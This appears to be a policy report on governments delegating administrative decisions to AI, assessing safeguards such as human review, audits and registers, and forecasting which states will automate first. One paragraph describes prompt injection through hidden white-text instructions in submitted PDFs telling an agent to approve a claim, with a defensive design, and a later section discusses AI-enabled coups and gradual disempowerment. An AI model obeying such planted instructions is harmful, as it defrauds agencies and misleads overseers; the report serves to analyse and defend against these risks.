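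The easiest safeguards to copy are practical ones. Before launch, an agency can run its software on old files and compare the results with what officials decided. It can require evidence for the exact period before claiming a debt, and stop collecting while the person disputes it, as the Royal Commission recommended. The UAE or Kazakhstan could adopt all of these within months, and both have a reason to, because wrong decisions lose them money and goodwill too. They have much less reason to create an audit court that can publish the government's error rates, as Brazil's did.

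## Do the safeguards in use work?

Every country in the OECD's survey has some safeguards for AI in government, but most lack many of the ones that could stop a bad system. Of the 36 countries, 14 require a risk assessment before use, 12 have internal review committees, 11 audit systems after deployment, eight have a feedback or complaint channel for citizens, and six keep an open register. For generative AI, the OECD similarly found that 27 countries had ethical guidelines, but only seven had an accountability framework for misuse or errors. Some governments have added safeguards since the survey.

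A country could have all five safeguards and still refuse benefits to people who are entitled to them, so the evidence on whether each safeguard works matters more than how many it has.

### Can officials catch the machine's mistakes?

Nearly every legal regime relies on human review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents on the subject. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

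Green argues that most research contradicts all three approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but typically to detain people whose scores favored release. Explanations of an algorithm's recommendations don't reliably help either, and in some studies they made people trust wrong recommendations more.

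Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers can raise the risk level by hand, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study that found they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) reports the same figure from a later audit, which had limited data.

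Such a high rate of agreement is hard to interpret, but a low rate isn't necessarily reassuring either. In an experiment described by the EU Policy Lab (2025), Italian and German professionals made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They rejected the advice in almost half of cases, yet they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. If Kazakhstan publishes how often examiners change the AI's disability drafts, it should therefore also publish how often the changes were right.

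The best evidence in favour of human review comes from American child protection. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who decide which calls to a child abuse hotline need investigation. The staff were less likely to follow the software when it showed a wrong risk score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of 4,681 cases. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to choose which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would be taken into care within two years. Children in that group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Grimon and Mills also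 estimate that teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to simulate that comparison because letting the algorithm decide by itself was legally and practically impossible.

These social workers had information the score lacked, such as what the caller had just reported, and they discussed each case as a group. The tool gave them a number to consider, whereas an official at level 3 receives a finished decision with reasons. An examiner who sees only the AI's summary of a medical file has little to compare it with. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that officials must be able to override a system without harming their careers, which is difficult if their managers count the cases they close.

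Green also objects that requiring human review can legitimise bad systems. An agency may adopt software that it would otherwise have had to improve or abandon, because an official is there to catch the errors. If something goes wrong, the official gets the blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

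Green wants agencies to show that their form of human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. This seems right, although the child protection trial suggests that human review can do more good than Green's survey of the research implies. An agency could test its reviewers cheaply by adding files with known errors to their queue and counting how many of the errors they catch. Airports do this with baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into scans of ordinary bags.

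### Canada's impact assessment

Canada has one of the oldest compulsory impact assessments, which covers federal systems developed or bought since April 2020. Its questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers place a system at one of four impact levels, which determines the protections it needs. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

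Compliance in Canada started slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported that the only assessment so far had come from the Treasury Board, the department in charge of the rule. By April 2024 the public register had 18 assessments, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. Researchers had found 303 uses of AI in government agencies by then, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*.

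Dividing 18 by 303 would give a misleading compliance rate. The Treasury Board pointed out that many of these uses, such as monitoring nature, don't directly affect people or businesses and need no assessment. But the government doesn't seem to have published how many systems did need one. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that nearly half of the published assessments concerned immigration, so either the immigration department automates an unusual amount or other departments have been less diligent.

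The Treasury Board evidently had doubts too. In the autumn of 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official sign a report before each system's launch confirming that it complied. Its stated goal, five years after the directive took effect, was to "increase and verify" compliance. It also proposed that departments record complaints and cases in which officials overrode the system, and use both to find faults. Those records would probably be more useful than another set of questions, because they describe what happened after launch.

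A completed assessment may do little for the people affected. Canada's system for sorting visitor visa applications by risk has a published assessment and a review by the National Research Council. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. Applicants still struggled to understand the decisions, and tried to work out the criteria from one another's experiences. The assessment also failed to capture the harm that long waits cause. People who post on Reddit aren't typical applicants. An assessment may also have improved the system before anyone applied, but no study appears to have compared the error rates of systems with and without an assessment.

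Definitions are another weak point, because even a well-designed questionnaire can't help if a department can argue that a tool falls outside the rules. The immigration department also uses Chinook, a tool that condenses visa files so that officers can decide faster. Lawyers have complained of generic refusals that seem unrelated to the evidence applicants sent. The department says Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, isn't AI and makes no decisions.

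### How complete are the registers?

The Dutch register covers some sensitive uses of algorithms. Its 13 entries on policing include facial recognition and predictive models, according to Scassa in *Canada's proposed AI Register*. But in October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in 70 central government organisations and found only 5% of them in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems. Some were only experiments, and the register has grown a good deal since.

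Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. Almost a year later, parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in it. The OECD more recently counted 131. Estonia, with about a fiftieth of Britain's population, has documented almost 170 uses of AI in the public sector. The two lists have different rules about what to include, but the British government is very unlikely to use fewer such systems than Estonia's.

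Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, listing over 400 systems from 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and classed 86% of the systems as internal. That label can be misleading. For example, only staff use the visa sorting system, but it affects everyone who applies. The entries also contain little information about how much discretion officials keep, what training they need or how uncertain the results are. Scassa considers the register a useful starting point and suggests adding whether a human oversees each system and at what stage.

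A complete register would still not correct any decisions. It could give a journalist or lawyer a place to start, but the best-known scandals came to light through complaints, leaks, lawsuits and parliamentary questions. The groups that sued over SyRI already knew it existed, but they didn't have its risk model, which a register entry normally doesn't contain.

### Appeals and audits

Appeals correct many mistakes, but only for the minority who use them. Private Medicare plans in America refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023, according to KFF, a health policy organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and the plans at least partly reversed 81.7% of those. That means about 300,000 refusals were corrected and 2.8 million were never re-examined. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the other refusals were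 presumably sounder. But if even a fifth of them were wrong, more mistakes went uncorrected than were corrected on appeal.

People also rarely appeal in other systems. Few Dutch drivers contest their fines. Claimants appeal against fewer than one in ten decisions on Britain's main disability benefit, though they win roughly two thirds of the cases that reach a hearing. Officials make these benefit decisions, so low appeal rates aren't unique to software.

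GAO found in 2017 that Americans with a representative at a disability hearing won benefits at nearly three times the rate of those without one. Representatives prefer promising cases, which explains part of the difference.

An appeal also normally settles only one case, as each tribunal ruling against Robodebt did. When an appeal against a software decision succeeds, the agency should have to search for everyone affected by the same error. This is easier with software than with officials because software tends to repeat the same fault.

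Auditors can draw their cases from all refusals, as Brazil's did, so they can find people who never complained. In 2022 the Dutch audit court examined nine government algorithms and found that six failed basic requirements, exposing the agencies to risks such as bias and unauthorised access. Audits usually come after the harm, and agencies can ignore them, as American agencies have often ignored GAO's advice on old computers. But audits have uncovered more about automated decisions than registers or impact assessments have.

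### What agents change

Human review of every decision becomes impractical at high volumes. Suppose an AI agent makes a million decisions a year. If checking a file takes ten minutes, one official can check about 10,000 a year, so the agency would need about 100 officials to check them all. Under pressure, they would probably start approving files without reading them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes officials who approve every decision from those who monitor exceptions and those who review overall performance. At high volumes, only the last two roles are realistic.

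Random sampling would let one official estimate the error rate of an agent that decides a million cases. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, the official could check 2,000 files in about nine weeks and would find about 20 errors, enough to estimate that the true rate is between 0.6% and 1.5%. But the sample would identify only about 20 of the 10,000 people with wrong decisions. It could also miss a fault that affects only 500 people with an unusual kind of pension, because it would include about one of them. Agencies should therefore take extra samples from small groups and from refusals.

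Agents can also spread an error between agencies. If an agent misreads a payslip and writes the wrong income into a shared register, the tax office, the childcare scheme and the housing department may all act on it, leaving the person with three decisions to contest. If every agency uses the same model, an agent that checks another agent's work may misread the payslip in the same way. To limit this, an agency could store what an agent has inferred separately from what an employer or official has confirmed.

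Applicants may try to manipulate an agent through the documents they submit. A language model processes instructions and evidence as the same kind of text, so a PDF could contain an instruction to approve the claim, hidden in white text. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned later that year that this weakness may never be fully fixed. A sensible design would let the model extract facts from documents but leave the decision to a separate program that never receives the text. An applicant could still cause the model to extract a false income, but forged payslips already pose that risk.

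Governments that rely on foreign suppliers also risk losing access to their AI. Ukraine's Diia.AI runs on an American model, and most governments lack a domestic model of similar quality. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said that it had not cut off services to the court. If a ministry's AI agents stopped working, it could be unable to pay benefits. Suppliers also routinely retire old models, and agencies then have to test new ones on their own cases. Models with public weights, which a government can run on its own computers, reduce both risks but need more technical staff.

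Finally, an agency can lose the people who know how to do the work, as Trelleborg lost most of its caseworkers. The remaining staff may also lose their skills, as a 2025 study of Polish doctors suggests. After the doctors got used to an AI tool for colonoscopies, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before they had the tool. The study was not randomised, so other changes may explain part of the drop. An agency could protect itself by giving officials a random 5% of cases to decide without AI. That would preserve their skills and provide the comparison between software and staff that Brazil's auditors lacked.

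According to Global Government Forum, the OECD says agents need clear records of automated actions and points at which users can review, challenge or override them. These safeguards are necessary but would do little against hidden instructions or a sudden loss of service.

### Officials who can refuse

Officials may protect the public from deliberate abuse as well as from mistakes, because a government that wants to do something unlawful needs people to carry it out. In 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax service, a list of people connected with the campaign of George McGovern, President Nixon's election opponent, and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, who agreed that he should do nothing. Walters then locked the list in a safe.

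*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, delay them or leak them. If AI systems loyal to one leader could replace these people, a small group could seize or keep power without much cooperation. The danger would be greater if someone had secretly built in that loyalty, or if only a few people had access to the most capable systems.

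*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how citizens could lose influence over the state gradually, without anyone plotting to seize power. States have served their citizens partly because they depend on them for work, taxes and cooperation. As AI takes over more of the work, including the work of government, states have less reason to listen to citizens. Each step may look like a sensible way to improve efficiency, and by the time people object, they may have little bargaining power left.

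Past cases give reason to doubt that officials are a reliable check. Under German occupation, Dutch civil servants maintained population registers that helped the occupiers find Jews. Australian officials ran Robodebt for years although lawyers had warned that it might be unlawful. Officials also sometimes refuse lawful orders. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, denied marriage licences to same-sex couples after the Supreme Court ruled that they could marry.

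AI systems could also refuse orders, perhaps more consistently than frightened officials, and Davidson and colleagues recommend building systems that obey the law and won't assist a coup. But whoever controls a system may be able to retrain it, change its instructions or switch to a more obedient one. Replacing thousands of officials takes longer and attracts attention. Officials can also testify in court about what they were told to do, while an AI system's records may be held by the people who gave the order.

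The strength of the refusal argument depends on what the government automates. A tax calculation with fixed rules is fairly hard to turn against individuals, because someone would have to write an exception into the code. An agent that accepts instructions in ordinary language is easier to abuse, since a minister's aide could tell it to look closely at 200 particular people. The risk is also greater in policing, tax investigations and residence permits than in parking. The agents now in use are too limited to remove much of the protection that officials' refusals provide, and nobody has measured how often those refusals prevent abuse. But a state could lose this protection gradually, without any single decision to give it up.

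Some precautions require few resources. An agency can require two people to approve any change to an AI agent's instructions, and send a copy of each change to a court or auditor that the government doesn't control. It can also leave decisions to investigate or punish a named person to human officials who are legally protected if they refuse. These measures would do the most good in authoritarian states, which are the least likely to adopt them.

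### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

| Safeguard | Evidence that it works | Main condition or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit of real cases | Good: audits have found errors in decisions that nobody had contested | Auditors need access to files and freedom to publish |
| Appeal | Good for people who use it | Most people don't, and each ruling may help only one person |
| Officials who use AI as one source among several | Fairly good, mainly from child protection | They need their own information and enough time |
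| Officials who sign finished decisions | Weak, and often unfavourable | They tend to miss the errors that matter |
| Impact assessment | Little on results; compliance uncertain | Agencies assess their own systems |
| Public register | Little | Incomplete, and few details about individual decisions |
| Separating the model that reads documents from the program that decides | Sound in principle, little public evidence from government | False facts can still get through |
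| Officials' ability to refuse | Historical examples on both sides | Hard to measure, and replacement removes it |

No trial in government has measured the benefits of testing software on old case files before launch, but comparing Robodebt's income averages with a few hundred real payslips would have exposed the error within weeks.

Governments have tended to choose safeguards that are easy to add to their existing procedures. A department can fill in a questionnaire or have an official sign a decision without giving outsiders any power. An independent audit can embarrass a minister, which probably helps explain why so few countries in the OECD survey audited their AI systems.

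## Which states will probably go first, and under what safeguards?

The United Arab Emirates is the state most likely to hand a large part of its administration to AI first, but it probably won't do so before 2031. This forecast, like the scores and probabilities below, is a judgement made for this reference. It can't be calculated from past cases because no international dataset counts automated decisions and no state is known to have reached the threshold yet.

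### What would count

A state reaches the threshold when, in at least three national services, learned models or AI agents take most individual decisions at level 4 or above. Five conditions make this checkable:

- The service applies one national law to at least 10,000 cases a year, whichever offices run it.
- Each decision settles somebody's rights or duties. Sending out a copy of a certificate or taking a payment does not count.
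- More than half of the decisions over six consecutive months take effect without an official deciding the case.
- The model or agent settles the outcome. It either chooses the result or makes an assessment, such as a property value or a poverty score, that fixed rules turn into a result. Copying a date from a payslip isn't enough.
- The government, an auditor, a court or independent researchers publish figures that show all this within a year.

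This definition excludes automated decisions made by software that only applies fixed rules. If those counted, Denmark would already qualify, with illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation. Even without them, Denmark may have a head start. Its property valuations use machine learning, so they probably count as one service. Its farm subsidies use image recognition and might count as a second, if the software decides claims from the images rather than only flagging them for a check.

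The definition excludes one of the safer designs, in which a model reads the documents and a separate rule-based program decides, so a careful state could automate a great deal and never qualify. The last condition also makes secretive governments less likely to qualify. Without that condition, the UAE's chances would be a few percentage points higher.

### Did readiness rankings predict adoption?

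Rankings of AI readiness have not worked well as forecasts. *Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019* (Miller and Stirling, 2019), published by the consultancy Oxford Insights, ranked 194 governments by how ready they were to use AI in public services. It gave equal weight to 11 indicators, such as whether a country had an AI strategy and how many AI start-ups it had. The OECD's first *Digital Government Index* (González-Zapata and Piccinin Barbieri, 2020) compared the digital policies of 33 countries in the same year. The table compares both indexes with the systems governments later ran, and adds the latest Oxford Insights ranks.

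| State | Oxford Insights 2019 | OECD 2019 | Oxford Insights 2025 | What it was running by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1 | Not covered | 7 | AI assistants for most officials; automatic tax bills |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 2 | 3 | AI tools for officials; automatic travel authorisations |
| Germany | 3 | 26 | 6 | Online forms that some offices still print out |
| Sweden | 6 | 33 | 23 | Large-scale automated decisions, mostly without AI |
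| Estonia | 23 | 18 | 21 | Automatic grants and refusals of unemployment benefit |
| South Korea | 26 | 1 | 5 | AI that drafts tenders and finds households in need |
| Brazil | 40 | 16 | 22 | Automatic grants and refusals of pensions |
| Kazakhstan | 65 | Not covered | 58 | AI drafts of disability decisions |
| Saudi Arabia | 78 | Not covered | 15 | Probably automatic cash support and documents |
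| Togo | 162 | Not covered | 124 | Nothing comparable now, but a learned model chose who received aid in 2020 |

The ranking was most strikingly wrong about Togo, which used machine learning to decide who got emergency payments a year after it came 162nd. Germany came third but has delegated little outside tax and social security.

The OECD Digital Government Index did no better than chance at identifying countries that automate decisions. Denmark, Norway, Estonia, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden all let software decide cases on a large scale. Their average rank in 2019 was 19.5, while six countries picked at random from the 33 would average 17. Sweden came last; scores depend on central strategies and formal requirements, and Swedish agencies had automated their work with few of either. Mapstack's *The OECD Digital Government Index 2023* notes that the index doesn't measure whether services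 are digital or whether people use them.

Oxford Insights did much better, placing all six in its top 23. But most of that automation already existed in 2019, so the ranking did not predict it.

Public First, a research company, surveyed public servants for its 2026 index and classed Singapore, Saudi Arabia and India as "advanced adopters" of AI. It classed Germany, France and Japan as "cautious adopters", with AI mostly confined to limited or specialist use, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in public sector AI adoption*. The cautious adopters had looked readier in the 2019 Oxford Insights ranking, with an average rank of 7, compared with 32 for the advanced adopters. This is only a rough test of the ranking, because six countries are too few to prove much and officials who like their AI tools haven't necessarily delegated anything to them.

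The OECD reports that France has every item in the index's AI maturity component, which includes strategies, ethics bodies and transparency rules. But French public servants still describe a cautious administration.

Missing data distorts the rankings too. China came only 20th in 2019, partly because one source didn't cover it, and Miller and Stirling wrote that they would have expected it at or near the top. In the latest edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) rank China eighth and think complete data would probably put it higher. They also changed the index to measure how far a government can use AI to benefit the public, which includes helping industry and managing AI's risks, so it is a less direct guide to administration than before.

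Small errors can move countries several places in the Government AI Readiness Index. *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) lists China sixth and South Korea eighth in the version published in December 2025. A month later, Oxford Insights corrected its data, and South Korea moved up to fifth, ahead of China. Before the correction, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation had celebrated a "record" 99.63% for digital public services in *+14 spots in a year* (2025). In the corrected table, Ukraine scores 80.24 for public sector adoption, and Estonia scores 99.63.

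That adoption score is the most relevant part of the index here. Estonia comes first on it, the UAE second and Brazil fourth, which fits their records better than their overall ranks do. But Albania scores 68.95 and the United Kingdom 68.93, so the score can't be measuring how much administration either has automated. The rankings help separate states that have working digital services from those that don't, but they are a poor guide to which of the capable states will delegate first.

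### What other forecasters expect

Published forecasts are much bolder than the one below, partly because their thresholds are easier to meet. Gartner (2026), a research firm that advises technology buyers, predicts that at least 80% of governments will use AI agents to automate routine decisions by 2028. One agent in one agency would presumably be enough for a government to count. Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2029, 60% of government agencies would use agents to automate over half of their transactions with citizens, up from less than 10% in 2025. This is closer to the threshold used here, but a transaction may be only a payment or an enquiry.

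Gartner also expects that by 2029, 70% of agencies will require explainable AI and a "human in the loop" for all automated decisions that affect services to citizens. If an official had to approve each case, these systems would be at level 3 at most. But Gartner seems to mean a looser requirement that is compatible with level 4, since it describes humans keeping authority over exceptions, appeals and high-risk cases. Gartner doesn't explain in its press releases how it arrived at any of these percentages.

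The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, forecasts which tasks will suit AI agents, not how many governments will automate them. Experts scored 70 government functions on what agents could contribute, then subtracted a score for difficulty and risk. Checking documents ranked in the top ten, as did preparing and awarding tenders. Calculating benefits and issuing licences were in the middle group, and assessing eligibility came 61st.

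The gap in readiness between calculating a benefit and deciding who qualifies is plausible, and it resembles the split that let Trelleborg automate social assistance. The high ranking of tenders is harder to accept, because Albania's Diella has yet to award a contract. The report also presents as a finding that half of the functions show medium or high readiness, but this follows automatically from defining the low group as the bottom half of the list.

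It also quotes a less optimistic Gartner forecast, that companies and other organisations will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or weak risk controls. Both forecasts could come true if most governments use agents somewhere but many projects fail.

*Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) says that the capabilities of agents are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them, and that agents are unlikely to develop identically in each country. It gives no percentages.

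### Scoring eleven states

The scores below run from 0 to 2. For foundations, 2 means that digital identity and linked registers are in general use. For old systems, 2 means that they rarely get in the way. For executive drive, 2 means that a state's leaders have set dated targets for AI in public services and can enforce them, and 1 means that only one of these is true. For law, 2 means that no general rule seems to stop a learned model from deciding cases, 1 means that this needs a specific law or that the legal position is unclear, and 0 means that the law mostly forbids it. These four scores add up to a score for speed. The fifth score, for independent checks, covers safeguards, and 2 means that courts, auditors and journalists can obtain the facts and publish them.

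| State | Foundations | Old systems | Executive drive | Law | Speed | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Kazakhstan | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Singapore | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Denmark | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Estonia | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
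| Finland | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Germany | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

None of the four fastest states gets the maximum score for independent checks. China is not included because outsiders know too little about its systems to score them.

Kazakhstan's speed score is 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6, and Denmark's is 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. Doubling the third term, executive drive, raises Kazakhstan to 8 and Denmark to 6, which puts Kazakhstan alone in second place. But drive may produce announcements more reliably than it produces automated decisions. Without drive, both states score 4, level with Estonia and South Korea and behind Saudi Arabia and Singapore.

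The UAE ranks first however the four columns are weighted, because it has full marks in all of them. But two of those scores are generous. The federal data-sharing policy dates only from April 2026, and the legal score is based on there being no known obstacle, not on a law that clearly permits AI to decide. If both scores fell to 1, the UAE would have 6, the same as Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Singapore.

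The table also leaves out experience. Denmark has used a machine-learning model to help set property values for years, while the UAE's new agents still assist officials. This experience is a good reason to rate Denmark's chances higher than its 5 points indicate.

### The forecast for 2028 and 2030

The percentages give the chance that at least one state in each group will reach the threshold by the end of the year.

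| Group | 2028 | 2030 | Functions likely to lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, Saudi Arabia | 12% | 30% | Document and permit renewals, business licences, tax checks |
| Denmark, Estonia, Singapore, South Korea | 15% | 35% | Property valuation, tax deductions, farm subsidies, import clearance |
| Kazakhstan | 4% | 15% | Social aid, renewal of disability status |
| Finland, Germany, United Kingdom, United States | 4% | 15% | Travel authorisations, customs, simple tax cases |
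| All other states, including China | 5% | 15% | Business registration, residence registration, pensions |
| Any state | 25% | 55% | |

If the groups were independent, the chance that at least one state succeeds would be about 35% by 2028 and 72% by 2030. The totals in the table are lower because the groups will tend to succeed or fail together. Better models would help all of them, and a disaster in one country would make others more cautious.

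The UAE is the most likely single state, with about a 10% chance by 2028 and 25% by 2030. Denmark is next, with 7% and 17%. The second group as a whole is ahead of the Gulf states because it has four members, publishes more and has longer experience of letting software make decisions.

The figures for 2028 are low mostly because there is little time. Three services would have to be running by July 2028 to have six months of results by the end of that year. Some would first need a new law, and all would need testing on old cases. Models may already be accurate enough for many renewals and simple claims, but few agencies have measured this on their own files. By 2030, governments will have had time to try again after a failed first attempt.

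In the first group, the leading functions are those where the state can grant most requests. An agent that renews residence permits could approve 95% of cases and pass the rest to an officer, which would meet the definition without any automatic refusals. The second group will probably start from what it already automates. A Danish or Korean agency could add a learned model to an existing system to decide the cases that fixed rules reject, but most of the caseload would meet the definition only if the model decided the ordinary cases too.

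Kazakhstan could delegate decisions suddenly, because its AI already drafts disability decisions and recommends who should get social aid. The government would only have to stop requiring an official's signature. But its officials insist that people make the final decision, and the ministry has published no error rates that would justify letting the AI decide alone. Finland is unlikely to go first as long as its law requires people to write the decision rules in advance. It may well automate more cases than the UAE does, but with rule-based software, which this report doesn't count as AI.

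### Two forecasts for the UAE

The UAE will very probably announce that it has met its 50% target for agentic AI, with a chance of about 80% by the end of 2028 and 90% by the end of 2030. These chances are high because the government decides what to count, judges ministers by their progress, and announced success for its paperless and mobile programmes. The remaining 20% for 2028 allows for a delay, a quiet change of target or a supplier problem.

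Its chance of meeting the stricter definition by then is 10%, one-eighth as high. Converting internal work such as finance and recruitment would help meet the government's target but not the stricter definition. Agents that complete an application but leave the decision to an officer would not help meet the stricter definition either. An announcement in 2028 is likely whether or not AI decides people's cases, so it should not change anyone's estimate much.

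### The safeguards each group will probably have

In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, the main safeguards will be internal technical controls, such as logs, access limits and central monitoring. There is about a 90% chance that the UAE will be monitoring most of its federal AI agents from one place by the end of 2028, because it has already built much of the system. There is only about a 15% chance that residents will have an enforceable right to have an official review a federal AI decision, and perhaps a 5% chance that an independent auditor will publish error rates. The technical controls could catch an agent that suddenly refuses twice as many permits, but they will do little for someone whose refusal looks normal in the statistics.

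Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany and South Korea will rely mainly on statutory limits and appeals. In the EU states, the AI Act's duties for systems that assess benefits are due to apply from December 2027, unless the EU postpones them again. People there will usually be able to challenge a decision in court. Since few people appeal, these countries also need audits of uncontested cases. There is perhaps a 50% chance that at least one of the five will publish such an audit of a machine-learning model's decisions by the end of 2028.

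Singapore and the United States will depend more on guidance to agencies. American agencies can waive the requirements for high-impact AI. Singapore's guidance may work better because its agencies are well staffed, though outsiders will find this hard to check. Britain falls between these two groups. Its law gives people a right to human intervention in many automated decisions, but its rules on testing and publishing algorithms come mostly from government policy.

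Kazakhstan will probably keep the official's signature as its main safeguard, along with the right under its AI law to contest automated decisions. The signature will become less useful as the number of drafts grows, unless the ministry checks whether examiners still find mistakes.

The UN's latest survey also stresses that officials must retain responsibility for decisions, according to Xinhua. Most governments will accept this in principle, since naming a responsible official is easy. They will differ more in whether that official has the time and information to disagree with the AI.

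### What would change the forecast

A major failure would set back delegation most in democracies. If a learned model wrongly refused benefits to tens of thousands of people in one democracy, the second group's chance for 2030 might fall from 35% to about 20%. It wouldn't fall to zero, because earlier scandals didn't stop governments from automating simple grants. A similar failure in the UAE would probably matter less, unless it affected investors and skilled workers whom the government wants to keep.

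Losing a foreign supplier would hurt the UAE more. Its federal platform has partners such as Microsoft and Google Cloud, and a long interruption could halve its chance for 2030. Gartner expects 65% of governments to introduce some requirements for technological independence by 2028, according to the Australian version of its 2025 release. Such rules make suddenly losing a supplier less dangerous but can delay projects, since agencies have to replace or duplicate systems that already work.

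Court rulings could slow delegation or speed it up. If the EU's Court of Justice applied its SCHUFA reasoning to public authorities, the outputs of many systems that only recommend or draft would legally count as automated decisions. Agencies would then have to make human review genuine or ask parliament for a law that lets them do without it. Genuine review would slow delegation, but a clear law could speed it up after a year or two because agencies would no longer have to fear that a court might annul thousands of decisions.

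A good trial result would be the strongest reason to raise the forecast for the second group. If a Danish or Estonian agency gave the same files to a model and to experienced officials, and the model made fewer wrong refusals, the group's chance for 2030 should rise to about 50%. Ministers would have evidence to show parliament, and officials would find it harder to defend the slower human process.

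Mira, the UAE's assistant for public services, will provide earlier evidence when it launches in March 2027. If it approves passport and permit renewals without an officer, the UAE's chance for 2028 should double to 20%. If it only fills in applications, and the government has published no figures on automated decisions by the end of 2027, the chance should fall to about 4%.
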